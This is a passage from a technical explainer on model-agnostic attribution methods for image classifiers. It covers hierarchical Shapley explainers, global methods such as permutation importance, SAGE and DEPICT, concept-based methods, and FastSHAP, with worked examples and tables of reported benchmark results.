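where Q is whatever is already visible outside T. In words, the explainer considers T₁ once with its sibling visible and once with it hidden, and averages the two results. It works like this:

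1. Run the network on the fully visible and the fully hidden image.
2. Cut the image in half across its longer side, and run the network with only one half visible, then with only the other.
3. Score each half by its average contribution with the other half visible and hidden.
4. Pick the region with the highest total score, cut it in half and repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Spread each remaining region's score evenly over its pixels.

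If the first cut happened to separate the dog from the sky, the dog would get 0.875 and the sky 0.005. Splitting the dog into head and body would then take four more evaluations, two with the sky visible and two with it hidden.

Each further level doubles the number of situations in which the explainer has to consider a region. After d levels of complete splitting, there are 2^d regions with 2^d situations each, so the number of evaluations grows like 4^d:

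| Regions | Levels | 4^d |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 256 |
| 256 | 8 | 65,536 |
| 65,536 (every pixel of a 256 × 256 image) | 16 | 4.3 billion |

This is the square of the number of regions. Ten random orderings of 256 regions would take only 2,570 evaluations, so a full hierarchy can require more computation than sampling ordinary Shapley values. The partition explainer saves evaluations mainly by splitting only the regions with high scores. But if a region contains equally strong evidence for and against a category, the two cancel out, so the region scores low and the explainer does not split it.

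### Splitting only the regions that matter

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) introduces h-SHAP, a method that ignores irrelevant regions. It divides the image into four quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes 2⁴ = 16 evaluations. It discards every quadrant whose value is no higher than a threshold, divides the others into four again, and stops at a minimum size chosen by the user. All the remaining regions get the same score, so the map shows where the evidence is but not which part of it matters most.

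For an image of n pixels with k relevant ones, h-SHAP needs at most 16 · k · log₄(n) evaluations. A 256 by 256 image with ten relevant pixels takes at most 1,280. If every pixel were relevant, h-SHAP would have to split every region, which would take about 350,000 evaluations.

Teneggi and colleagues prove that h-SHAP gives exact Shapley values if the model detects a single concept and outputs 1 whenever any part of the image contains it. Their example is a blood smear that counts as infected if at least one cell is infected. The model with ten interchangeable pixels also meets this condition, and h-SHAP would correctly give each pixel a value of one tenth.

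The condition is much less plausible for ordinary photographs, where the network combines evidence from several places. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if both eyes of a face are visible, and the eyes lie in different quadrants. In the first round, each of these two quadrants gets a value of one half. In the next round, h-SHAP processes one quadrant at a time and hides everything outside it. The output then stays at 0 no matter which parts of the quadrant are visible, so h-SHAP discards both eyes.

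### Hierarchies that follow the image

Straight cuts have another disadvantage. The partition explainer may need many splits to isolate an object that lies across several of its rectangles. LIME's superpixels fit objects better, but LIME can't refine them if the first division is poor. Rashid and colleagues combine the two approaches with a *binary partition tree*. Starting from single pixels, the algorithm repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest value of

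(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

until one region covers the whole image. It then runs the merges in reverse, using the partition explainer's rule to decide which region to split next. Building the tree needs no evaluations of the network. Rashid and colleagues report that it locates objects with fewer evaluations than straight cuts, and that participants in a study with 20 people preferred its maps.

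O-Shap, the method of Zhou and colleagues, also uses the network's output to build the hierarchy:

1. Find edges in the image, and treat each area enclosed by edges as a region.
2. Show the network each region on its own and record the score.
3. Merge neighbouring regions with similar scores, and repeat until one region is left.
4. Compute Owen values for this hierarchy.

Merging is meant to keep the levels consistent, so that if the network recognizes a dog in a small region, it also recognizes one in the larger region around it. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that their hierarchy always has this property. But the proof assumes that a merged region scores about the average of its parts, and nothing in a neural network guarantees that.

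They also say that O-Shap computes a value for every pixel, and that the number of evaluations it needs is between the square and the cube of the number of pixels. For a 224 by 224 image, even the square would be 2.5 billion evaluations. O-Shap took only 2.5 seconds per image on ResNet50, so it presumably stops at regions much larger than a pixel.

Zhou and colleagues compared O-Shap with other methods on ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. Besides the energy-based pointing game, which gives the first column, they measured the overlap between the map and the outline and the match with a rectangle around the object. Higher is better in each column:

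| Method | Score on object | Overlap with outline | Match with rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-Shap | 0.569 | 0.338 | 0.471 |
| SHAP | 0.566 | 0.278 | 0.615 |
| h-SHAP | 0.478 | 0.225 | 0.494 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.503 | 0.142 | 0.365 |
| Occlusion | 0.470 | 0.179 | 0.402 |
| RISE | 0.265 | 0.130 | 0.373 |

O-Shap's only clear win was on overlap with the outline, the test that suits it best because regions that follow edges naturally fit an outline. Its lead over SHAP in the first column is negligible. It lost to both SHAP and h-SHAP on the match with the rectangle, and h-SHAP was about five times as fast. As with the pointing game, a good fit doesn't show that the network relied on the object.

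The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of O-Shap's regions. Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of explanation with straight cuts and with SLIC superpixels, but they present the results only as six example images, without scores.

### Shapes as variables

MorphoSHAP, by Prabhakaran and colleagues, uses shapes as its regions. It finds connected areas that are brighter or darker than a given level and fills any holes in them. Doing this at many levels gives shapes that either lie inside one another or don't touch. The method then drops shapes that largely overlap with ones already chosen and estimates Shapley values with KernelSHAP.

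Each shape also gets one of eight size classes and a geometric label, such as "circle" or "elongated". MorphoSHAP can therefore produce sentences like "The prediction is mainly supported by a large complex structure". The labels mean the same thing in every image, so users can compare them across a dataset.

The labels aren't entirely reliable, however. Prabhakaran and colleagues write that ResNet-50 relies mostly on rectangles to recognize street signs, with a share of 46.2%. But in their results table, rectangles account for only 10.0% and "complex" shapes for 36.0%.

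They tested MorphoSHAP on five datasets and three networks. The table compares it with straight cuts and with binary partition trees, giving the insertion score first (higher is better) and then the deletion score (lower is better):

| Dataset | MorphoSHAP | Straight cuts | Binary partition tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.876 / 0.126 | 0.847 / 0.280 | 0.792 / 0.175 |
| Galaxies | 0.876 / 0.116 | 0.843 / 0.083 | 0.811 / 0.074 |
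| Satellite images | 0.885 / 0.116 | 0.683 / 0.384 | 0.633 / 0.330 |
| Birds | 0.889 / 0.257 | 0.889 / 0.280 | 0.907 / 0.292 |
| Tissue | 0.820 / 0.144 | 0.552 / 0.143 | 0.452 / 0.139 |

The binary partition tree scored better than straight cuts on deletion for four of the five datasets, but worse on insertion for four of the five. Fitting the regions to the image therefore didn't consistently improve the explanations.

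MorphoSHAP had the best insertion score on four datasets, with a very large lead on satellite and tissue images. But each method revealed the image in its own units, which for MorphoSHAP meant one shape per step, whatever its size. If the first of 20 shapes covers half the image, the network receives half the image after a twentieth of the steps. A method with 50 equal-sized superpixels would need half its steps to reveal as much. Part of MorphoSHAP's lead may come from this difference, so a fair comparison would have to reveal the same number of pixels at each step.

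MorphoSHAP was also six times as fast as KernelSHAP with superpixels, although both were limited to 1,024 coalitions. One possible reason is that many images contain only a few shapes and so have fewer coalitions to run. An image with nine shapes, for example, has 512.

In one study, 43 participants chose MorphoSHAP as the easiest explanation to interpret in 60% of trials. When they had to guess the category from the highlighted parts alone, they were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. These results show that people can read the maps, but not that the maps describe the network correctly.

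### Small evidence in large regions

Large regions can hide what a user is looking for. Suppose a network detects a suspicious spot 8 pixels wide in a photograph of skin. In a 7 by 7 grid, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so the spot takes up a sixteenth of its cell. Even if the cell gets a high score, a doctor can't tell whether the network reacted to the spot or to a hair next to it. If the spot adds 0.30 to the network's output and the healthy skin around it subtracts 0.28, the cell's score is only 0.02 and the cell looks irrelevant.

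Cells as small as the spot would solve this, but the image would then have 784 of them, and ten random orderings would take 7,850 evaluations instead of 500. LIMA's running time rises even faster, increasing eightfold from 49 regions to 100.

Hierarchies are meant to avoid this choice by using small regions only where they are needed. They work well if the large region around the spot already has a noticeable score. If it doesn't, h-SHAP discards the region and the partition explainer leaves it whole. Faint spots are particularly difficult for a binary partition tree because it merges regions of similar colour first. A spot that barely differs from the surrounding skin becomes part of a larger region early on, and the explainer then needs many splits to separate it again. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that MorphoSHAP may similarly work less well when a network relies on fine texture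 rather than clear shapes.

Smaller regions can improve one measure and worsen another. When Hartley and colleagues increased the number of superpixels in SWAG, the deletion score improved, but beyond 200 to 300 superpixels the maps became worse at locating objects.

### Whether the regions belong to the model

All these methods except the gradient-based superpixels and O-Shap choose their regions without using information from the network. One could object that the resulting explanation is no longer in terms of the features the network uses. The network may rely on the boundary between two regions, or on a texture that spans many of them, and a score for a single region can't represent either.

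The scores still describe the network, since they measure how its output changes when parts of the image are removed. Individual pixels aren't the units the network uses either, since a single pixel hardly affects the output. Ribeiro and colleagues even saw it as an advantage that an explanation can use different units from the model's, because the explanation is meant for a person.

The objection is stronger when the purpose is to discover something unexpected. With regions from Segment Anything, a map can assign importance only to things that another network has outlined. If a classifier recognizes boats by a faint watermark that Segment Anything treats as part of the water, the map will highlight the water. The region's score is correct, but a reader will probably conclude that the classifier relies on the water itself.

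O-Shap's merging step partly addresses the objection without using gradients, because it groups regions by how they affect the network's output. But its smallest regions still come from an edge detector, so it can't separate anything the edge detector has grouped together.

Users can check an explanation by repeating it with a different division of the image. If superpixels and a shifted grid both highlight the dog's head, the choice of regions probably isn't responsible for the result. If they disagree, the explanation reflects the choice of regions more than the network. The check doubles the number of evaluations, which is manageable with 50 regions but gives up some of the reduction in computation that regions provide.

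## Global importance when the variable is a pixel position

A map of regions explains one photograph, but a score for a whole dataset needs variables that exist in every image. Superpixels can't be used because the 17th superpixel of one photograph has no counterpart in the next. Pixel positions and the cells of a fixed grid do exist in every image, but Premise 4 is that scores for them don't make sense. Koenen and Wright name three common global methods: permutation importance, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects (ALE) plots. All three are easiest to understand on tabular data.

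### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one column of the table no longer matches the rest:

1. Run the model on all N rows and record the share of correct predictions, a.
2. Shuffle the values in column j among the rows and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model again and record the new share, aⱼ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles and average the results.

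The importance of column j is

Iⱼ = a − (average of aⱼ),  with a = (1/N) · Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is row i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and L is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Other measures of performance work too.

Suppose a model labels patients over 60 as high-risk and ignores their height. It gets all four of these invented patients right:

| Age | High risk? | Age after one shuffle | New prediction |
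|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | yes | 30 | no |
| 30 | no | 70 | yes |
| 65 | yes | 65 | yes |
| 40 | no | 40 | no |

The shuffle lowers the accuracy from 1 to 0.5, so age gets an importance of 0.5. Shuffling the heights would change nothing, so height gets 0. Du and colleagues mention the practical advantage that the columns don't have to share a scale.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

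Permutation importance gives one number per column. The other two methods each produce a curve showing how the prediction changes with the column's value.

Partial dependence sets column j to the same value v in every row and averages the predictions:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) · Σᵢ f(xᵢ with column j set to v)

The bicycle model predicts 1,000 + 150 × temperature − 40 × wind speed. If the average wind speed is 15, setting every day to 20 degrees gives an average prediction of 3,400 rentals, and setting every day to 21 degrees gives 3,550. The curve is a straight line that rises by 150 rentals per degree.

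If the table also has a column for the month, partial dependence runs the model on January days with 30 degrees. ALE avoids such rows:

1. Cut the range of column j into intervals, such as 10 to 15 degrees.
2. For each interval, take only the rows whose value really lies in it.
3. Run the model twice on each of these rows, with the value set to the lower and then to the upper end of the interval.
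4. Average the differences within each interval and add up the averages from left to right.

In the bicycle model, every day between 10 and 15 degrees gives a difference of 750 rentals. The model is only given days whose temperature is a few degrees off.

### The number of evaluations for a set of images

All three methods run the model on the whole dataset again for every variable. For 50,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels, and at an assumed speed of 1,000 evaluations per second, this takes:

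| Method | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, 50,176 positions, 10 values each | 25.1 billion | 290 days |
| Permutation importance, 50,176 positions, 5 shuffles each | 12.5 billion | 145 days |
| ALE, 50,176 positions | 5.0 billion | 58 days |
| Permutation importance, 196 patches, 5 shuffles each | 49 million | 14 hours |

In the first and third rows, each position is a single brightness value. With separate red, green and blue values, the computations in those rows would take three times as long.

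These times are long but feasible for a large organization. The evaluations are independent, so 145 graphics processors could shuffle every pixel position in a day. A single processor is enough to shuffle patches instead of individual pixels.

### A bright dot at a random position

An invented dataset shows why faster hardware would not help. All its images are black, except that half of them contain one bright pixel at a random position. A network reports whether an image contains a dot, and it is always right. Now shuffle one of the d positions across the dataset:

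- One image in 2d has its dot at this position. It almost certainly receives a black pixel in exchange, so the dot disappears and the prediction changes.
- Equally many images receive the bright pixel. Half of them had no dot before, so their prediction changes. The other half now have two dots, and the prediction stays the same.

The share of predictions that change is therefore

1/(2d) + 1/(4d) = 3/(4d)

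With 50,176 positions, this is about one image in 67,000, or less than one change per shuffle on average in a dataset of 50,000 images. At about 61% of the positions, no image in the dataset has its dot, so shuffling has no effect.

Larger patches make the effect measurable but no more informative. Shuffling any one of 196 patches changes about 0.4% of the predictions. The expected map is therefore flat, so any pattern in a measured map would be due to chance and would fade with more images and shuffles.

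The flat map is accurate, because the network relies on all positions equally. Any method that treats positions alike must give them equal scores, since positions are interchangeable in the dataset. But nobody could tell from the map that the network detects a dot. A local method such as occlusion avoids this problem, because hiding the dot in a single image switches the output from "dot" to "no dot", which marks exactly the right pixel. Averaging these local maps over the dataset produces a flat map again.

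If the dot instead always appears at the same position, shuffling that position changes half of all predictions, and shuffling any other position changes none. Permutation importance then works as well as it does for the age column, because the position has a fixed meaning.

### Duplicate pixels and unnatural images

Real photographs add two difficulties to those in the dot example. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, and a pixel taken from another photograph rarely fits its new surroundings.

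Suppose two neighbouring pixels are both bright in half the images and both dark in the other half. Three networks detect the bright pair in different ways, and all three are right about every image. Shuffling one pixel at a time gives:

| The network responds to | Importance of left pixel | Importance of right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| The left pixel only | 0.50 | 0 |
| The right pixel only | 0 | 0.50 |
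| Either pixel | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The networks behave identically on every image in the dataset. The scores differ only because shuffling creates images with one bright and one dark pixel, which never occur naturally.

Running a model on combinations outside its data is called *extrapolation*, and Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, criticize permutation importance for it. They prove that in a linear regression fitted by least squares, shuffling column j raises the squared error by an expected

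2 · β̂ⱼ² · Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

where β̂ⱼ is the column's coefficient and x̄ⱼ its average. The result depends only on the coefficient and on how widely the column varies, even if the column is closely correlated with others. A linear model continues in a straight line outside its data, so extrapolation does little damage. A deep network can do anything there. They conclude that a sound measure of importance takes at least one more model, for example one retrained without the variable.

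Not everyone considers this sensitivity a fault. Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), in *DEPICT*, point out that if a model uses only one of two correlated variables, permutation importance identifies which one, as it does in the table above. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the explanation. An engineer who wants to know how a network is built may welcome the difference between the three networks, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what they do with real images. If a deep network reacts erratically to an unnatural image, however, the score is no use for either purpose.

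In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose several ways to prevent extrapolation, such as replacing a value only with values that are plausible given the other columns. They report that their methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

This remedy works poorly on images because neighbouring pixels carry duplicate information. If the right pixel is bright, the left one must plausibly be bright too, so the replacement changes nothing and both pixels score zero in all three networks. In a photograph, a pixel's neighbours almost determine its value, so nearly every position would score close to zero. Using patches instead of pixels reduces this duplication but makes the unnatural edges larger.

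### Images whose positions keep their meaning

Koenen and Wright write that global scores per variable are "generally not appropriate for image data", and the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. In portraits that software has aligned by the eyes, the same positions show eyes in every picture. Researchers who compare brain scans often *register* them, or warp each scan to match a common template, so that a given position lies in the same structure in every patient. Premise 4 should be weakest for images like these.

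Handwritten digits are a partial test of global importance for pixel positions. The MNIST dataset centres each digit in a 28 by 28 grid. The middle position usually lies on a stroke in an 8 and inside the hole of a 0, so a network can use its value to help identify the digit.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, compared several global methods on a network trained on these digits. Their own method, SAGE, computes Shapley values for a model's accuracy instead of for a single output. It defines the value of a coalition S as

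v(S) = (loss when no variable is visible) − (loss when only S is visible)

where the loss measures the model's error over the dataset. In theory, two pixels that determine each other always get equal scores, so SAGE would split the credit in the example above evenly for all three networks. In practice, Covert and colleagues fill in the hidden pixels from other images without checking that they fit, so the extrapolation returns.

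SAGE gave the central region high scores, which is plausible. Permutation importance also generally gave the central region high scores, but the map was noisy, and many central pixels got negative scores. Retraining the network without one pixel gave meaningless scores, because the other 783 pixels made up for the missing one.

They then tested whether the scores add up correctly. They drew several thousand random sets of variables, trained a new model on each set, and compared its performance with the total importance of the variables in the set. A correlation of 1 would be perfect:

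| Method | Bank customers | Breast cancer genes | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Retraining without one variable | 0.98 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| SAGE | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Even with centred images, the correlation for the best methods is only about half as high as for the bank data. A likely reason is that different sets of pixels can carry some of the same information about the digit, so their combined importance isn't the sum of their scores. SAGE's map looked better than the one from permutation importance, but it didn't predict performance any better.

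Aligning the images therefore removes only one of the three difficulties. The map of the digits is meaningful, unlike the map of the random dots, but its individual scores are unreliable. The same probably applies to aligned faces and registered brain scans, where neighbouring pixels are at least as similar to each other as in the digits.

Averaging local Shapley values of the loss over every image would give the same scores as SAGE, but Covert and colleagues found that this took 100 to 10,000 times as many evaluations. SAGE is faster because it samples images and coalitions together, without completing the explanation of any single image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against using such scores to decide which variables to keep, since the properties of Shapley values don't guarantee that the highest-scoring variables make a good set.

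### Shuffling patches of X-rays and pet photographs

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tried shuffling on larger images and deeper networks. They divided greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled one patch at a time across a batch of images. They tested 11 networks on three datasets: chest X-rays with signs of COVID-19, photographs of cats and dogs, and chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung.

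Each dataset comes with outlines of the infection, the animal or the collapsed area. If an outline contains K pixels, the test takes the K highest-scoring pixels of the map and counts what share of them lie inside. A random map would on average score the share of the image that the outline covers. Averaged over the 11 networks, the results are:

| Method | COVID-19 X-rays | Cats and dogs | Collapsed lungs |
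|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled patches | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.015 |
| Plain gradient | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.023 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.016 |
| Random map | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.014 |

Shuffling did better than the other two methods on the COVID-19 X-rays but worse on the pets, where it barely beat a random map. We would expect this from premise 4. Patients stand in much the same position for a chest X-ray, so a given patch usually shows the same part of the body, while a cat can be anywhere in the photograph.

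However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Cedro and Chlebus define a patch's importance as the change in a performance measure over the whole batch, which would give every image in the batch the same map. But they present and score a separate map for each image. If their software recorded the change for each image separately, the method is a form of occlusion that covers each patch with a piece of another image. In that case, the varying position of the cats would not explain the low score.

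A random map is also easy to beat on the COVID-19 X-rays. A fixed map that highlights where lungs usually appear would beat it without any information about the network.

The third dataset gives little evidence about shuffling, because every method scored close to chance on it. The outlines cover only 709 pixels on average, less than three patches, and the networks may have relied on something other than the collapsed area. Larger networks didn't solve the problem either. The largest network of a family had the best maps in only 11 of 90 comparisons across all methods and datasets.

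### Shuffling concepts instead of pixels

A simple solution in the dot example is to shuffle whether each image contains a dot, instead of shuffling a pixel position, and redraw the images to match. Half of the predictions then change, so the score is 0.5, as high as it would be if the dot were always in the same place. The variable is now a *concept*, which a person can name and which means the same thing in every image.

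The difficulty lies in redrawing the images. To find out whether a network uses chairs to recognize a living room, nobody can simply swap the chair pixels of different photographs. Jabbour and colleagues solve this with a *diffusion model*, a network that generates an image from a written description by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Their method, DEPICT, works like this:

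1. Write a caption for each test image that lists its concepts, such as "2 person, 1 couch".
2. Train a diffusion model to generate images from captions of this kind.
3. Generate an image from every original caption, run the classifier on these images and record its performance, a′.
4. Shuffle one concept among the captions, so that some captions gain a couch and others lose one.
5. Generate new images from the shuffled captions and record the classifier's performance, aⱼ.
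6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, and take the average of a′ − aⱼ as the importance of the concept.

Step 3 compares generated images with each other, so if the classifier does slightly worse on all of them, the effect mostly cancels out.

DEPICT needs only the classifier's outputs, so it is model-agnostic. To test it, Jabbour and colleagues used classifiers whose true priorities they knew. These first estimate which concepts an image contains and then add up the estimates with fixed weights. DEPICT's scores should match the weights. For comparison, they also ranked the concepts with LIME and Grad-CAM, by measuring how far each method's highlighted area overlapped with the outline of each object. The correlations with the true importance were:

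| Classifiers | DEPICT | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classifiers of coloured shapes | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 15 room classifiers, each trained to rely on one object | 0.73 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| 6 scene classifiers with ordinary training | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

DEPICT did very well on artificial images and well on photographs when one object dominated. The result in the last row, which is closest to normal use, is inconclusive. With only six classifiers, the 95% confidence interval for DEPICT's correlation runs from −0.05 to 0.66, and LIME's correlation lies well inside it.

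The comparison also puts the two local methods at a disadvantage. An overlap score depends on an object's size as well as its importance, since a coarse map can't match the outline of a small object such as a remote control. The classifiers also use a list of concepts internally, which suits a method that shuffles concepts. However, Jabbour and colleagues also checked three ordinary networks without such a list, and DEPICT found the dominant object each time.

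They also trained three networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays that they had selected so that the disease always coincided with the patient's sex, age or body mass index. Nobody could mark a patient's age with an outline on an X-ray, so a map of pixels or regions would be hard to use here. They measured performance as the probability that the network scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Shuffling the patient's sex in the captions lowered it from 1.00 to 0.53. For the other two networks, it fell from 0.97 to 0.70 and from 0.85 to 0.59. (The paper's main text and its appendix disagree about which of these two networks relied on age.)

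### DEPICT's cost and its dependence on the generator

Jabbour and colleagues used 25 shuffles per concept for photographs and 500 for the coloured shapes. With 15 concepts and 25 shuffles each, a test set of 10,000 images requires about 3.8 million generated images. Classifying them at 1,000 images per second would take about an hour, while generating them at one second per image would take 43 days. In DEPICT, premise 3 therefore applies much more to the generator than to the network under study. The images don't depend on the classifier, though, so engineers could reuse them to compare several classifiers on the same test set.

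The diffusion model also has to be trained on the captions first. For photographs, Jabbour and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for 1.34 million steps of 64 images each, or about 800 passes through the training set.

The bigger risk is that the generator draws the wrong thing, and Jabbour and colleagues propose two checks for this. The classifier must perform about as well on the generated images as on the real ones, and tests with a second network that recognizes concepts must show that only the shuffled concept has changed. Only three of the six scene classifiers with ordinary training passed the first check. On the X-rays, shuffling age, sex or body mass index also changed how well the second network recognized lung lesions and other findings. Jabbour and colleagues therefore conclude only that the pneumonia networks relied on these characteristics "in some way", possibly indirectly.

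The second check covers only the concepts on the list. If the generator tends to add a carpet and a lamp whenever the caption mentions a couch, and neither is on the list, DEPICT attributes the effect of all three to the couch. It would also miss a network's reliance on a camera's watermark unless someone had included the watermark in the captions.

Shuffling captions doesn't entirely avoid extrapolation either. It can produce a caption with an oven and a bed but no other kitchen or bedroom furniture, and the generator then has to produce a room that contains both. The X-ray captions included the doctor's report, which sometimes mentions the patient's age, so a shuffled caption could give two different ages for the same patient. The resulting image looks more natural than one with shuffled pixels, but whether it matches the caption depends on the generator.

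### Removing concepts from real photographs

*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) avoids both the captions and generating whole images. For each photograph, a language model that can process images proposes concepts, such as "beak" or "feathers". A segmentation network outlines each concept, and an inpainter removes it and fills the gap. As in occlusion, the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence is the concept's score for that image.

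OCCAM averages these drops over all images of a category to turn the local scores into a global explanation. Averaging makes sense for concepts because "beak" refers to the same thing wherever it appears, whereas averaging over dot positions produced a flat map. OCCAM is model-agnostic and needs only 11 evaluations of the classifier for an image with ten concepts, but it also needs three other networks, one of them a language model with 27 billion parameters.

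Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a method from 2025 that locates concepts using the classifier's activations and gradients. They removed the regions each method found in 15,380 images. On ResNet-50, removing the most influential concept lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 94% with OCCAM and 84% with CE-FAM. OCCAM also found usable regions in 99.6% of the images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM.

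These drops depend on how much of the image a concept covers. In one example from Russo and colleagues, according to OCCAM's report on the category "macaw", the classifier relies on concepts like "parrot" and "plumage" and hardly at all on the beak or the eye. But removing "parrot" deletes the whole bird, while removing the beak leaves everything else in place. The classifier may use the beak and still recognize the bird without it. The same redundancy makes single pixels look unimportant. Russo and colleagues correct for size in another experiment, but not in these averages.

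### Concepts inside the network

The older way to measure concepts uses the network's internals. *Testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV), which researchers introduced in 2018, finds out whether a concept such as "striped" pushes a network towards a category such as "zebra":

1. Collect images that show stripes and other images at random.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations of one layer.
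3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction v that points from the random images towards the striped ones is the *concept activation vector*.
4. For each zebra image, calculate how the zebra score changes if the activations move slightly in this direction.
5. Report the share of zebra images for which the score rises.

Step 4 takes the dot product of v and g, the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. For example, in a layer with two activations, if g = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2 · 0.6 − 1 · 0.8 = 0.4. The result is positive, so stripes raise the zebra score for this image.

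TCAV takes one forward and one backward pass per image and layer, so it needs far less compute than DEPICT, but it is model-specific. It tests only concepts for which someone has collected examples. Cedro and Chlebus note that it produces no map of the image, so they could not include it in a test based on outlines.

Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, found that heat maps were enough to reveal simple biases but were of little use to people in complex cases. One explanation he considers is that a heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced the network, not which features in those parts mattered. For example, a map may highlight a dog's head without revealing whether ear shape or fur texture made the difference.

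His method CRAFT extracts the concepts from the network's activations. Fel describes this step as *dictionary learning*, which means finding a small set of building blocks whose combinations reproduce the data. If A is a table with one row of activations per image or piece of an image, the method looks for two smaller tables with

A ≈ U · W

Each row of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in an image. The second step estimates how important each concept is. Fel shows that existing methods for this step are attribution methods that treat concepts as variables, just as occlusion treats windows as variables. A column of U has the same meaning in every image, like the age column in a table of patients, so averaging over the dataset is reasonable.

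CRAFT needs access to the activations, so it is model-specific too, but it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as the watermark missing from DEPICT's captions. A person still has to look at example images and decide what each concept stands for.

The methods differ in where the concepts come from and in what access they need:

| Method | Source of the concepts | Access to the classifier | Model-agnostic |
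|---|---|---|---|
| DEPICT | Captions of the test images | Outputs | Yes |
| OCCAM | A language model | Outputs | Yes |
| TCAV | Example images chosen by the user | Activations and gradients | No |
| CE-FAM | A fixed vocabulary | Activations and gradients | No |
| CRAFT | The network's own activations | Activations | No |

MorphoSHAP is also model-agnostic and labels shapes the same way in every image, although "large complex structure" is a much vaguer concept than "couch".

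Premise 4 is thus an objection to using pixel positions as variables, and it applies equally to permutation importance and to gradients averaged over a dataset. Global model-agnostic explanations of image networks are possible with other variables. But Koenen and Wright set aside global model-specific methods because those methods need labelled concepts or a further optimization procedure, and DEPICT needs both, since it requires a caption for every test image and a diffusion model trained to generate images from such captions.

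## Training a fast explainer in advance

KernelSHAP explains each image from scratch, so even after 10,000 pictures of dogs, it needs as many evaluations of the model being explained for the next one as it did for the first. An *amortized explainer* is a second network that takes an image and outputs the attributions of all its regions in one forward pass. This approach still requires many evaluations of the first model, but only during the explainer's training.

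Nobody can compute the correct Shapley values for 196 patches, so such a network can't be trained on images labelled with them. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to train it without them.

### FastSHAP

FastSHAP keeps KernelSHAP's regression but lets the explainer network supply the coefficients, which are the attributions. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a training image, a category and a random coalition S, using KernelSHAP's weights as probabilities.
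2. Run the explainer on the complete image to get an attribution φᵢ for every region.
3. Add the same amount to every attribution, so that they sum to the difference in output between the fully visible and the fully hidden image.
4. Get the output v(S) for the masked image and compute the squared error (v(S) − v(∅) − Σφᵢ)², where ∅ is the fully hidden image and the sum covers the regions in S.
5. Adjust the explainer's weights slightly to reduce this error.

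Suppose the explainer gives the dog's head 0.40, its body 0.30 and the sky 0.18. Showing only the head raises the probability by 0.60, more than the explainer's 0.40, so that coalition pushes the head's score up, while showing only the sky leaves the probability unchanged and pushes the sky's score down. At the Shapley values of 0.64, 0.195 and 0.045, single coalitions still produce errors, but over all six coalitions these errors push the three scores down by exactly the same amount, and step 3 cancels any such equal shift.

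Jethani and colleagues prove that an explainer with enough capacity and data outputs exact Shapley values for every image if training reaches the lowest possible error. In practice, a single coalition gives a noisy estimate of how the weights should change. They therefore use paired sampling and average over many images, several coalitions per image and all categories at once.

The image experiments left out step 3. If the regression fits exactly, this always shifts every region's value by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. For the dog, the regression without this step gives 0.622, 0.177 and 0.027, each 0.018 below the Shapley value.

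By default, FastSHAP runs masked images through a *surrogate* instead of the original classifier. The surrogate is another network that learns to predict from a masked image what the classifier outputs for the complete one. Masked images are therefore familiar to the network that processes them, and the original classifier has to run only once per training image.

But the surrogate is trained only on the classifier's outputs for complete photographs, so the three networks that detect a pair of duplicate pixels in different ways would all get the same scores. Those scores help someone who wants to know which information in the image supports the prediction, but an engineer couldn't use them to find out which pixel a network uses.

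Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on Imagenette, a set of 13,394 photographs in ten categories, with a ResNet-50 classifier and a 14 by 14 grid of regions. They revealed or hid regions in order of importance and measured how often a separate evaluation network still agreed with the classifier:

| Method | Agreement when revealing (higher is better) | Agreement when hiding (lower is better) | Minutes per 1,000 images |
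|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP with surrogate | 0.82 | 0.61 | 586 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1,090 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

FastSHAP did well on both measures, although Grad-CAM came close on the second without any training. The evaluation network learned from masked images, much as the surrogate did, and this probably favours the two methods that use a surrogate.

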